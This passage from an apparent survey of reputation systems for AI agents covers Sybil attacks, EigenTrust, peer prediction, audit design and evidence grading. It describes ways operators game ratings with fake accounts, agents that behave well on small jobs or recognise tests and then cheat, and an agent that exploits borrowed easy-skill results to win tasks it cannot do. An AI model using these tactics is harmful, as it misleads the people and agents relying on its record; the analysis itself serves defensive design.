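To estimate ρ, a registry needs tasks with known answers. Suppose it gives two judges 100 results that it knows to be faulty, and each judge wrongly passes 20. If their errors were independent, both would pass about four of the same results. If both pass 12, the correlation is

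(0.12 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5

For a larger panel, the registry can do this for every pair and take the average. It needs many faulty results. With only 20, the expected overlap would be 2.4 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.8 at ρ = 0, a difference that chance could easily produce. The faulty results also have to resemble those real agents produce, because judges may make unrelated mistakes on simple arithmetic but the same mistakes on contracts.

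The registry cannot use the judges' agreement rate in place of the known answers. The two judges in this example agree on 84 of the 100 results, passing 12 and rejecting 72. Two judges with independent errors would also agree on 84% if each were wrong about 9% of the time. The registry therefore cannot tell from the agreement rate whether it has two accurate judges with independent errors or two mediocre ones that share many errors.

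### Can two accounts prove that they have different owners?

Separate control has been the hardest condition to establish between strangers on a network. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave these attacks their name, describes a network where participants know each other only through messages, each can create as many cryptographic keys as it likes, and no trusted authority assigns identities. In such a network, two accounts can prove that they belong to different owners only by doing something together that one owner could not do alone.

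Douceur describes tests of three resources, in which a participant asks all accounts to reply within a short time, store a large amount of unique data, or solve computational puzzles. He proves four limits on such tests. One is that an owner with 100 times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as 100 participants. Another is that if the accounts do not take the test at the same moment, one owner can repeat it to collect any number of accounts.

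The other two limits concern vouching, where a participant accepts a new account because q existing accounts recommend it. A group of cheats that controls q accounts can get any number of fake accounts accepted. If honest participants do not coordinate the timing of their tests, even an owner with minimal resources can show a different account to each set of q testers. With 1,000 honest participants and ten recommendations required, that owner can get 100 accounts accepted.

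These proofs still allow fake accounts to be limited if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all accounts at the same time, and an account needs more recommendations than there are cheats. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in large systems, though the proofs don't establish this. That practical judgement seems at least as sound for software agents, whose operators can rent extra computing power by the hour. A system may also be able to tolerate a limited number of fakes. If a registry can tolerate 30% dishonest accounts and each cheat can hold ten times as many accounts as an honest participant, it can tolerate roughly 3% cheats.

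The remaining option is an authority that gives each principal one identity. Some systems rely on one without planning to. Douceur points out that a network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on whoever allocates them. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that nobody gets two certificates. In practice, somebody has to check applicants manually or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Even then, certificates would show only that two raters are different, and a certified rater can still lie.

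### Scores that depend on where you stand

In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed that a large class of scores cannot make fake accounts useless without identifying anyone. They treat reputation as a calculation on a fixed network of accounts and the ratings between them. A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, so that renaming the accounts changes nothing. They proved that no symmetric score is Sybilproof, meaning that for each one there is some situation in which an owner can improve its standing with fake accounts.

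Suppose A has the best score in the network. The operator of another agent, C, can create a fake copy of every account except C's and reproduce all the ratings among the copies. The network now has two mirrored halves, with C belonging to both. A symmetric score is the same for A and its copy, so the operator owns an account with the same score as A. A plain average and a Beta score that weights all raters equally are both symmetric.

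The result does not cover scores that start from a particular account. A relying agent can compute such a score by measuring how much trust reaches a candidate through chains of parties it already trusts, with a limit on how much each link can carry. If the relying agent's contacts give C's operator at most one unit of trust, a thousand fake accounts behind that operator must share that unit. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which such scores are Sybilproof.

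One drawback of this protection is that two relying agents can get different scores for the same candidate, so there is no single public ranking. Another is that an agent that no trusted party knows gets no score. The network is also fixed in their model, whereas a real operator can first earn trust and then use it. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements for networks in which agents do work for one another.

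### EigenTrust and its trusted peers

A registry can still publish one ranking for everyone if it first decides whom to trust. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) proposed such a method for file-sharing networks, where some participants distributed fake files. Each participant, or peer, subtracts its bad experiences with every other peer from its good ones, sets negative results to zero, and divides each result by their sum. The trust a peer gives out therefore adds up to 1, so no peer gains influence by giving its friends enormous ratings.

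A peer's reputation is the trust others give it, weighted by their own reputations. If C is the table of normalised trust values and t the list of reputations, the method repeats

t ← (1 − a) × Cᵀt + a × p

until t stops changing. The list p divides a total weight of 1 among a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. Reputation can be pictured as the time that a wanderer spends with each peer. The wanderer usually follows a trust link, but with probability a it jumps back to a pre-trusted peer.

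Suppose P is a pre-trusted agent that gives all its trust to A. A gives 90% of its trust to P and 10% to agent C, which once served it well. C and a fake account trust only each other. With a = 0.1, the reputations are:

| Pre-trusted | P | A | C and its fake account together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (a = 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| P | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| P and the fake account | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.65 |

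Without a pre-trusted peer, the wanderer eventually reaches C's group and never leaves. When P is pre-trusted, the group's share falls to 0.30, and more fake accounts would not increase it because they would divide the same incoming trust. But if C's operator gets one account onto the pre-trusted list, the group holds most of the reputation.

Kamvar and colleagues stress that pre-trusted peers are essential and that no pre-trusted peer can be a member of a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few and leave the method of choosing them to later research. In their simulations, the algorithm still reduced unsatisfactory downloads when up to 70% of peers colluded.

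The method also prevents a peer from choosing its own scorers, because a hash of its identifier determines which several other peers compute its reputation. Kamvar and colleagues assume that a peer that provides genuine files will also rate others honestly. This assumption transfers poorly to AI agents, since an honest agent may be an excellent translator but a poor judge of other translators.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

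The evidence that pay and selection matter comes from pollution auditing, which had a similar problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. In a two-year field experiment with 473 plants, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned about half to a different arrangement. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

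In the new system, plants no longer picked their auditors. Auditors were randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers returned to re-measure a random sample of about a fifth of the readings, which is called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, although true pollution was typically higher. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

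The old auditors were separate companies that visited the plants with their own instruments. Their reports were unreliable even though they met the conditions of separate control and direct observation. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from each of random assignment, central payment and back-checks.

A registry could copy much of this design. Software can draw an evaluator at random, and a common fund can pay a fixed fee for every verdict. The draw has to be final, because an operator that can cancel and resubmit a request will do so until it gets a lenient evaluator. Back-checks may be cheaper than in Gujarat, since repeating a software test doesn't require a site visit.

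How well back-checks deter dishonesty depends on what an evaluator can lose. If a fifth of verdicts are back-checked, an evaluator that takes a $10 bribe for a false pass will be caught one time in five, so losing its position has to cost it more than $50 to deter it. An auditing company with an office and a licence can lose far more than that, but an evaluator that is only a blockchain account may lose a few cents and return the next day under a new name.

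A back-check in Gujarat also measured a physical quantity. The engineers and the auditor might read different values, but nothing made their instruments likely to miss the same pollution. If a registry re-checks an LLM judge's verdict with another copy of the judge, the copy will probably repeat any mistake. An agent can also change between the two measurements, or recognise a test and take more care than usual. The Gujarat plants cleaned up partly because a regulator could punish them. Accurate reports about agents will have a comparable effect only if relying agents use the reports when choosing which agents to rely on.

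### Paying raters to predict each other

Back-checks need someone who can find out the truth. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed a way to reward honest ratings without such a person. The method, now called peer prediction, compares each rater's report with that of another rater who dealt with the same agent.

Paying raters simply for agreeing with each other would not ensure honest reports. Suppose four in five agents succeed 90% of the time, the rest succeed 40% of the time, and every client knows these figures. A client whose task failed should still think there is a 60% chance that another client of the same agent saw a success, because most agents are good. If raters were paid for agreeing, this client would do best to falsely report a success.

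Peer prediction pays for the forecast that a report implies. A client that saw a success should expect another to have seen one with probability 0.85. The system therefore translates a report of success into a forecast q = 0.85, and a report of failure into q = 0.60. It then pays

1 − (x − q)²

where x is 1 if the other client reports a success and 0 if it reports a failure.

| This client reports | Other client reports success | Other client reports failure |
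|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Failure | 0.84 | 0.64 |

A client that expects the other client to be honest earns more on average by telling the truth than by lying, even though nobody ever learns what really happened. If it saw a failure, it earns 0.76 by telling the truth and 0.70 by lying. If it saw a success, it earns 0.87 and 0.81.

This holds only as long as the other clients are honest. If they all report success regardless of what they saw, each earns 0.98 every time, compared with an average of 0.85 for honest clients. A lone honest client that reports a failure gets only 0.84. Accounts with the same owner can easily coordinate their reports, so C's operator would collect both the payments and the good ratings.

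Shared errors have the same effect as a conspiracy. Suppose most clients grade work with the same LLM judge, and one client checks a result by hand and finds a fault that the judge nearly always misses. That client can expect another client to report success with probability 0.95. Reporting the fault would correct the record, but it earns 0.83 on average, while keeping quiet earns 0.94.

An honest report of failure is also worth only 0.06 more than a false report of success, so a modest bribe from the rated agent's operator would outweigh the difference unless the payments were large. And the clients must know roughly how common good agents are, which is part of what a reputation system is supposed to find out. Peer prediction can encourage separate raters to take some care, but the registry has to establish by other means that they are separate.

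### Grading the evidence: AgentStripes

Some recent proposals record how strong each piece of evidence is. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rate how well developers have built one released version of an agent. It covers 40 capabilities, such as stopping an endless run. Each capability gets a rating from 0 to 3 and, separately, one of seven evidence levels. The score is the rating multiplied by the credit for its evidence.

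| Level | Source of the evidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | nobody could assess it | 0 |
| E1 | documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | the developer's own runs, with integrity checks | 0.85 |
| E4 | published tests that anyone can run again | 0.95 |
| E5a | the assessor's own tests | 1.00 |
| E5b | tests by a party independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 |

The method gives substantial credit to the developer's own runs, so it also guards against invented ones. The developer must use hashes to tie the records to the exact version tested, and the assessor repeats a random sample of the runs where possible. Records that fail these checks drop to E1, the level for documentation alone. This procedure resembles a back-check and works best where a rerun gives a clear result.

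E5b requires the tester to be independent of both the developer and the assessor. Any language model that supplies responses in the tests must also come from a different provider than the agent's own model. This only partly addresses shared errors, because accurate models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. The definition does not cover who selects the tester or who pays them, and the researchers changed both in Gujarat.

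The credits are rough. A rating of 3 based on documentation earns 0.50, slightly more than the 0.47 for a rating of 2 based on what an assessor found in the code. An assessor's tests and fully independent tests earn the same credit, and independence matters only for the highest of the model's eight levels. Naik and colleagues set these values by judgement and acknowledge that nobody has calibrated them.

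They applied the model to 30 public agents using only code and documentation, so the levels that depend on runs are still untested. When language-model judges reassessed the same files, 27 of the 30 agents kept their overall level, but only 11 of 22 did when the judges saw a different selection of files. The choice of evidence can thus affect an agent's level a good deal, even if the evaluator is consistent and honest.

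Unlike a registry rating, an AgentStripes result expires. It applies to one version of an agent, so a new release needs a new assessment. Results that depend on a model endpoint lapse when the endpoint changes, and nobody may reuse a result after twelve months without reassessing the agent. These rules handle staleness better than a fixed half-life, provided somebody notices when the agent or endpoint changes.

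### Signed scores: AGTP-TRUST

Hood (2026) proposes a market of score providers modelled on credit bureaus in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (AGTP-TRUST). The document is an early draft by one author for a proposed agent protocol, and several of its parts are placeholders. An issuer collects evidence about an agent, computes a score between 0 and 1, and signs it together with the time of the calculation. Before using the score, a relying agent must check the signature, range and time, and recognise the issuer.

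This would keep C's operator from inventing its own issuer, as long as relying agents are selective about which issuers they recognise. The draft recommends that issuers publish their methods and give no weight to properties an agent attests for itself, although each issuer may choose its own formula. It reserves a place for other agents' opinions but does not yet define how issuers should collect them.

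The freshness rules cover the age of the score, not the age of the evidence. An issuer could recalculate A's score every minute from its twelve-day-old ratings and give each result a new timestamp. For purchases, Hood recommends that relying agents accept only scores less than 30 seconds old. The draft also advises issuers to refresh such scores at least every five minutes, but a score refreshed every five minutes would be fresh enough for a purchase only a tenth of the time.

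In Hood's June version, whose tiers the current version keeps, an agent can earn the highest identity tier by proving that it controls a web domain or by having its registration entered in a public log. These checks tie an agent to a lasting name, but they do not show that two agents have different owners, since one operator can register many domains.

Hood concedes that the protocol cannot protect against a compromised issuer, which can sign any score for any agent it covers. He suggests that relying agents combine scores from several independent issuers. Three issuers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would count as 1.5 independent issuers by the formula for judges. Errors could easily be that correlated among issuers that buy their evidence from the same monitoring service or grade it with the same model.

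### Limiting what one principal can contribute

A cap limits each principal's influence, however many ratings it files. Suppose C has 12 successes in 20 genuine jobs, and its operator adds 60 false successes today. Without a cap, the scoring rule gives C 0.88. If the cap counts all the operator's ratings as one, C scores 0.60, barely above the 0.58 it would score without any false ratings.

The cap works only if the registry can link accounts controlled by the same operator. If the operator spreads the 60 ratings over 60 accounts that nobody can connect, the score returns to 0.88. Xiong and colleagues' proposal to limit accounts with a common funder would catch some of these accounts, but it would also group strangers who use the same exchange. The protocol in Christiano's *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) limits the damage each malicious user can do while honest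 users continue to deal with one another. But the limit applies per user, so a principal who can enter as a hundred users could do up to a hundred times as much damage.

A strict cap also wastes honest evidence. A client that has assigned A a thousand tasks knows far more about A than a client that has assigned it one, yet both would count the same. Letting a client's influence grow slowly with its number of ratings, for example in proportion to the square root, would use more of the first client's knowledge, but it would also reward a cheat for splitting its ratings among many accounts.

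The proposals address different conditions, as a comparison with the Gujarat design shows:

| | Control | Pay | Selection | Observation | Errors in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits | separate companies | fixed fee from a central fund | random | on site | other engineers re-measure a sample |
| AgentStripes, level E5b | third party | not specified | not specified | test runs | any responding model from another provider |
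| AGTP-TRUST | issuer that the relying agent recognises | not specified | relying agent decides which issuers count | recommended | several issuers recommended |
| Cap per principal | limits each known principal | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |

### What independence costs

Independent evidence is scarcer. Xiong and colleagues' Sybil filter left most rated agents on Base with no ratings, and there will never be as many tests by paid evaluators as automatic grades. Results from a small number of tests also depend heavily on chance. Ten independent tests of D would measure its success rate with a standard error of 0.14, about the same as the 0.15 error of D's lenient judge. The tests become clearly better only with 20 or more. A registry with a small budget may therefore get more from using its independent tests to correct an automatic judge than from using them alone.

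Careful evaluation also takes time. If a tester needs a week to report, and results have a three-day half-life counted from the date of the work, each result has 20% of its weight left when it arrives. If an AgentStripes assessment took two weeks, an operator that releases a new version every week would never have a current result.

These costs fall more heavily on newcomers. A $500 assessment would cost an established agent with 10,000 jobs five cents a job, but a new agent with ten jobs $50 a job. A score that starts from trusted parties also disadvantages an agent that none of them has dealt with. EigenTrust is meant to give newcomers no advantage, while Hood's June version recommends that issuers start new agents between 0.40 and 0.60, which again gives a failed agent a reason to change its name. Subsidising first assessments would help newcomers, but only if operators could not claim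 the subsidy repeatedly under new names.

Proving that raters are separately controlled usually requires giving up some privacy. To show that two raters are different, someone has to know who they are, and a public list of each principal's accounts would reveal which companies it hires and how often. Kamvar and colleagues wanted EigenTrust to keep peers anonymous by attaching each reputation to an identifier such as a username, not to an outside identity such as an internet address. An authority could check identities in private and issue certificates that show only that each holder is unique, but it would still hold the list. Direct observation can also reduce privacy, because an evaluator that grades real work may have to read the client's contracts or medical records. Invented test cases avoid this, though an agent may handle them differently from real ones.

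Finally, somebody has to decide which evaluators count, and that gives them a great deal of power. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru observe in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* that the centralised or implicitly trusted parts of a reputation system are more prone to attack. A bribe that would otherwise buy one false rating could buy a place on the list of trusted evaluators. A few accredited evaluators could also charge high fees, exclude competitors, or favour the kind of agent that suits their tests. If they all adopted the same judge model, the registry would in effect have replaced thousands of unreliable raters with one or two that look reliable, and operators would only have to learn that model's weaknesses.

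## How should an agent choose when the available evidence is flawed?

A relying agent that has to place a job now can use only the ratings that already exist. It can ignore the flawed ones, but avoiding one flaw makes it harder to avoid another. Outsiders need time and money to produce independent evidence, so an agent that accepts nothing else will have less evidence, and much of it will be old. Fresh evidence is easier to find, but it tends to come from operators and automated judges.

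If the relying agent ignores every rating more than three days old, agent A has no record, and C, the worst of the four, still ranks first. If it instead ignores the ratings from C's operator and from D's related judge, only A and B have a record, and B ranks slightly higher. If it applies both rules, the strictest option, only B is left. B succeeds 70% of the time, which makes it the third-best agent.

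Independent checks are also expensive compared with the work they check. *Anduin* covers 66 million payments from agents to services between March and August 2026, with a median of $0.01, and cites minimum charges of around $1 for outside evaluation. At those prices, evaluating one call in a thousand would add 10% to the cost of a typical call.

### Correcting the four scores

Some flawed evidence can be repaired. The table corrects the original scores one step at a time.

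| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Ratings from C's operator excluded | 0.61 | 0.63 | unrated | 0.82 |
| D's work regraded by an unrelated judge | 0.61 | 0.63 | unrated | 0.70 |
| After five successful trial calls to A | 0.77 | 0.63 | unrated | 0.70 |

Excluding the ratings from C's operator leaves C with no ratings. D's work was real, so if the results still exist, an unrelated judge can grade them again. In this example, the judge passes 15 of the 20 results, which gives μ = 16/22 and a score of 0.70. But 20 results is a small sample, and if the judge had passed only 13, D would score 0.62 and rank just below B.

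Regrading cannot show whether A's old ratings still apply, but the relying agent can find out by giving A five small tasks and checking the results itself. If all five succeed, A has 7.375 effective successes and 0.125 effective failures, so μ = 8.375/9.5 and the score is 0.77. The three rated agents are now in their true order, and C, the worst agent, has no score.

### Trial calls before a commitment

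With trial calls, the relying agent doesn't have to choose between fresh and independent evidence, because it produces the evidence itself. But five calls are a rough test. The chance of five successes is 0.77 for A and 0.08 for C, the same as with five references picked at random. If A fails one call, its score is 0.697, just below D's. If the relying agent gave all four candidates the same test, the chance that at least one of B, C and D passed would be 41%.

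Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how much work will follow. Suppose the relying agent knows that D succeeds 75% of the time, and thinks A is equally likely to be as good as before or to have dropped to 50%. Five calls to A would then produce 1.375 failures on average, compared with 1.25 if D did the same work. There is a 40% chance that A passes all five, and the relying agent could then expect A to succeed about 93% of the time. Averaged over all trial outcomes, switching from D to A only if A passes all five would prevent about seven failures over the next 100 tasks. The trial itself would add an eighth of a failure on average and require the agent to check five results. If there were no more tasks to place, the trial would have no benefit.

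Language models may not run such trials unless a program makes them. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model send 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two other agents. One answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, and before each choice the model saw how both had done so far. In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one agent within the first few questions, and in many runs it was the worse one. Choosing the worse agent led to five extra failures in 50 questions here, but it would lead to 17 or 18 if the two agents were A and C.

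Choi and colleagues compared the models with the upper confidence bound, a standard rule that picks the agent with the highest optimistic estimate. The rule found the better agent far more consistently than the models did. In separate experiments with groups of agents, models prompted to balance trying other agents against using the best one so far often did worse than random choice. Newer models may explore better, but a relying agent doesn't need them to, because ordinary code can apply the rule.

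The reputation score pulls an agent with little evidence toward 0.5, which is sensible for a single important job. An optimistic estimate instead rates that agent higher because it might turn out to be good. After the first two corrections, adding one standard deviation of the beta distribution to μ gives A 0.93, D 0.82, B 0.80 and C 0.79, so A is the first to try. The relying agent could use the optimistic estimate to choose which agents to test and the more cautious reputation score to choose which to hire.

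A trial tests an agent's ability only on the kind of task tried. It can't rule out later cheating, because an operator that plans to cheat will do a few small jobs honestly and wait for a large one. The relying agent should therefore choose trial tasks that resemble the real job and whose results it can check, and still limit how much it could lose after the trial.

### What to keep with each rating

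The relying agent could make these corrections only because it knew when A's clients filed their ratings, who controlled the accounts that rated C, and which model graded D. A registry that keeps only totals loses this information. Registries should store each rating with the date of the work, the party that supplied the rating and the party that judged the result, so that a relying agent can apply its own rules later.

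*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a record that comes close to this. It holds the agent, the task, the method of checking, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and any later dispute or penalty, but has no separate field for the person or system that did the checking. A relying agent could see that an expert reviewed C's work without learning that the expert works for C's operator. The paper does recommend assigning checkers at random and considering their past reliability, which would require recording who they were.

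Excluding C's ratings means its quality is unknown, not that it is poor. Because the scoring rule still gives an unrated agent 0.5, a registry should list such agents separately instead of ranking them above agents with poor records. It should also be slow to punish an agent for receiving false praise, because anyone can submit it. On a blockchain where a rating costs less than a cent, a competitor could buy A twenty obviously fake endorsements to get A expelled.

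The next safeguard is to limit what one principal can contribute. If a registry cannot tell which accounts belong to the same principal, a relying agent can use a score that starts from its own dealings. *Anduin* does this with payments. Suppose a buyer already pays a weather service, and another customer of that service also pays a map service. *Anduin* rates the map service by following this chain of payments. To get a good rating, an attacker must therefore spend money at a service the buyer already uses.

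In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating *Anduin*'s ratings cost about 20% of what those buyers spent, while manipulating a method that only counts shared customers cost 0.9%. *Anduin*'s top recommendation was the next new service the buyer paid in 23.6% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. The ratings therefore predict which services buyers choose, but the payments don't show whether those services worked.

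### More evidence when more is at stake

A relying agent should demand more evidence for a job that could cost it more. If a success is worth G and a failure costs L, hiring an agent with success rate p pays off on average only if

p > L / (G + L)

The last column of the table shows how many successes in a row an agent needs before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. An agent exactly at the minimum rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a run.

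| Loss from a failure | Minimum success rate | Successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| equal to the gain | 50% | 5 |
| 9 times the gain | 90% | 29 |
| 99 times the gain | 99% | 299 |

A's true rate of 95% is good enough for the second row, but it would complete 29 tasks in a row only 23% of the time. A longer test that allowed a few failures would be fairer. A is not reliable enough for the third row, and few agents will have 299 recent, independently checked results on the same kind of task. For jobs in that row, a relying agent would do better to check the result before acting on it or to reduce how much it can lose.

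Tomašev and colleagues would replace the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular kind of work, partly to stop agents from building a score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. An agent that needs a legal document translated would look for a credential in legal translation from an issuer it recognises. After a job, the client would sign a statement naming the agent, the task, the date and the specification that the work met. This preserves the age and source of the evidence, but C's operator could still use another account to sign such a statement for C.

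Tomašev and colleagues would also match an agent's permissions to the risk. An agent doing routine, reversible work could have standing access to ordinary tools. In health care or critical infrastructure, it would get access only for the duration of the task, sometimes after a person had approved it. A sudden fall in its reputation would cancel its access at once. This limits the damage from an agent that has gone wrong, but a burst of false bad ratings could also stop A halfway through a job. They list such sabotage among the threats to their system. They also warn that if checks are expensive, some users might not be able to afford safety, and they want tasks such as financial transactions to have a minimum level of checking that no agent may skip to save money.

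*AgentReputation* similarly gives each agent a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work, and weights the evidence on a card by its age and the strength of the checks. Chishti and colleagues give the example of choosing an agent to audit a financial program that holds $10 million. The first candidate has a 92% success rate over 500 debugging tasks, checked by automated tests, and has done 10 security audits, checked by automated scanners. The second has done 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of the audits successful. A single score would probably favour the first candidate. The framework ignores the debugging and favours the second, whose audits were reviewed by experts. It could also reject the first candidate or require a larger deposit from it.

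The better-documented candidate may still not be good enough for a $10 million program. It fails about 15% of its audits, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points based on 30 results, so the relying agent might do best to hire neither candidate. The framework also ranks methods of checking from weak to strong but doesn't specify how much more an expert's review should count than a scanner's. Chishti and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

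Neither proposal includes an experiment. There are good reasons to tie evidence to a kind of work and to the size of the loss, but nobody has shown that credentials or reputation cards lead to better choices.

### Limiting the loss: AgentValve

In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) built and tested a system that limits how much money can be at risk while the evidence is uncertain. Each agent trusts others up to a set amount of money. Suppose the relying agent trusts a partner up to $20, and the partner trusts C up to $20. The relying agent may pay C $5 only if at least $5 of trust is available on each link. The system then reserves $5 on each link until the relying agent reports how the job went.

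| Report | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| good | frees the $5 on each link and adds a direct link of $5 to C |
| neutral, or none by the deadline | frees the $5 on each link |
| bad | permanently removes $5 from each link |

Any new accounts behind C would have to share the same $20, just as they would with scores that start from trusted parties. So the total that honest agents have at risk at any moment cannot exceed the trust they have extended directly to dishonest ones.

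In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, the amount at risk stayed at this limit. It grew in proportion to the number of accounts under two simple policies that set spending limits by counting positive feedback or adding up its value. Those policies don't limit the total amount at risk, so the comparison confirms the design's logic more than it measures how real attackers would do.

The protection is expensive for small payments and excludes many legitimate ones. On Ethereum, admitting a payment over one direct link cost about $0.04 to $0.21, or 4 to 21 times the median payment in *Anduin*'s data, although cheaper blockchains exist. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links from real Ethereum transactions and tested 100 payments on it. The system admitted 41 when it could split a payment over four paths of up to six links, and 50 when it could use eight paths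 of up to ten links. For 44 of the rest, no combination of paths of any length had enough trust. In an artificial network with 8,192 agents and far more links, the system admitted 85% of payments with the first setting and 100% with the second.

The limit caps how much a client can lose at any one moment, but not its total losses over time. If C does twenty $5 jobs well, the client's direct link to C grows to $100, and C can then take $100. If the client does not notice a bad result before the deadline, its trust in C is restored automatically, and C can cheat it again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. AgentValve also does not identify the best agent, so a relying agent needs another way to choose.

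### Borrowing evidence from related skills

Separate records for each kind of work leave little evidence in each. Ignoring 500 debugging tasks is reasonable if debugging reveals nothing about security auditing, but many skills are related. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study how much a relying agent should borrow from one skill to estimate another. Their estimate of an agent's ability at a given skill is

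Σ wₖ nₖ oₖ / Σ wₖ nₖ

where nₖ is the number of results the agent has on skill k and oₖ is its average score on them. The weight wₖ is 1 for the skill the job needs, smaller for related skills and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose an agent has succeeded at one of two payment tasks and at 36 of 40 tasks that involve splitting expenses. With a weight of 0.1 on the expense tasks, its estimate for payments is (1 + 3.6) / (2 + 4) = 0.77 instead of 0.5.

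A simulation of 12 agents with four skills tested when it helps to borrow results from one skill to estimate an agent's ability at another. It measured regret, the gap in true ability between the chosen agent and the best one for the skill. When agents differed widely and had one result per skill, borrowing from a closely related skill reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107. With more results per skill, the advantage disappeared because each agent's direct record was informative enough. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing made the choice slightly worse, but a version that estimated the relation between skills from the data avoided this.

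Results from real agents give only weak support for scoring each skill separately. Xia and Wang used published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps. Choosing the best agent for each app, instead of the best agent overall, raised the success rate from 48.8% to 54.2%. They picked each winner using the same results that measured the gain, so the gain could not have been negative and may be partly luck. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the average score rose by only 0.01. Neither comparison involved borrowing, so the evidence for borrowing comes from the simulation.

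### Gaining standing through an easy skill

Borrowing lets an agent use good results at an easy skill to get work it cannot do. If the agent has no results on the harder skill, only the easy skill remains in the formula. Its weight and number of results appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel out, so the estimate for the harder skill equals the agent's score on the easy one, whether that score comes from one result or a thousand.

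Xia and Wang added such an agent to the AppWorld data. It had perfect results with the note-taking app but no ability with the phone app. Among the real agents, the two skills were closely correlated (0.86). The relying agent began sending the added agent the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. Limiting the number of easy results did not help, because one was enough to mislead the relying agent. Estimating the relation between the skills from the data did not help either, because the skills really were correlated among the real agents.

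Asking when the evidence was produced, who it came from and who judged it would not reveal the problem with this agent. Its results could be from this morning, produced for genuine clients and checked by a program, but they are misleading because they concern a different task.

The attack takes so little effort partly because this estimate doesn't adjust for how little evidence it rests on. Under the scoring rule used for the four agents, one easy success borrowed at a weight of 0.1 would raise an unrated agent only from 0.5 to 0.501. The agent would need 43 such successes to overtake D at 0.70. That is harder, but 43 easy tasks may still take little effort compared with the work they bring in.

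In Xia and Wang's test, the only defence that reduced regret was refusing to borrow evidence for an agent with no direct results on the skill. This brought regret back to 0. An agent can get past this rule by attempting the harder task and failing. After one recorded failure, it needed 64 easy successes to take first place again, and after two or more, 64 were not enough. The rule also shuts out an honest agent that is good at the harder skill but has had no chance to show it. That agent is unknown, like C after the first correction, and the relying agent would learn more from a few trial calls than from any amount of borrowed evidence.
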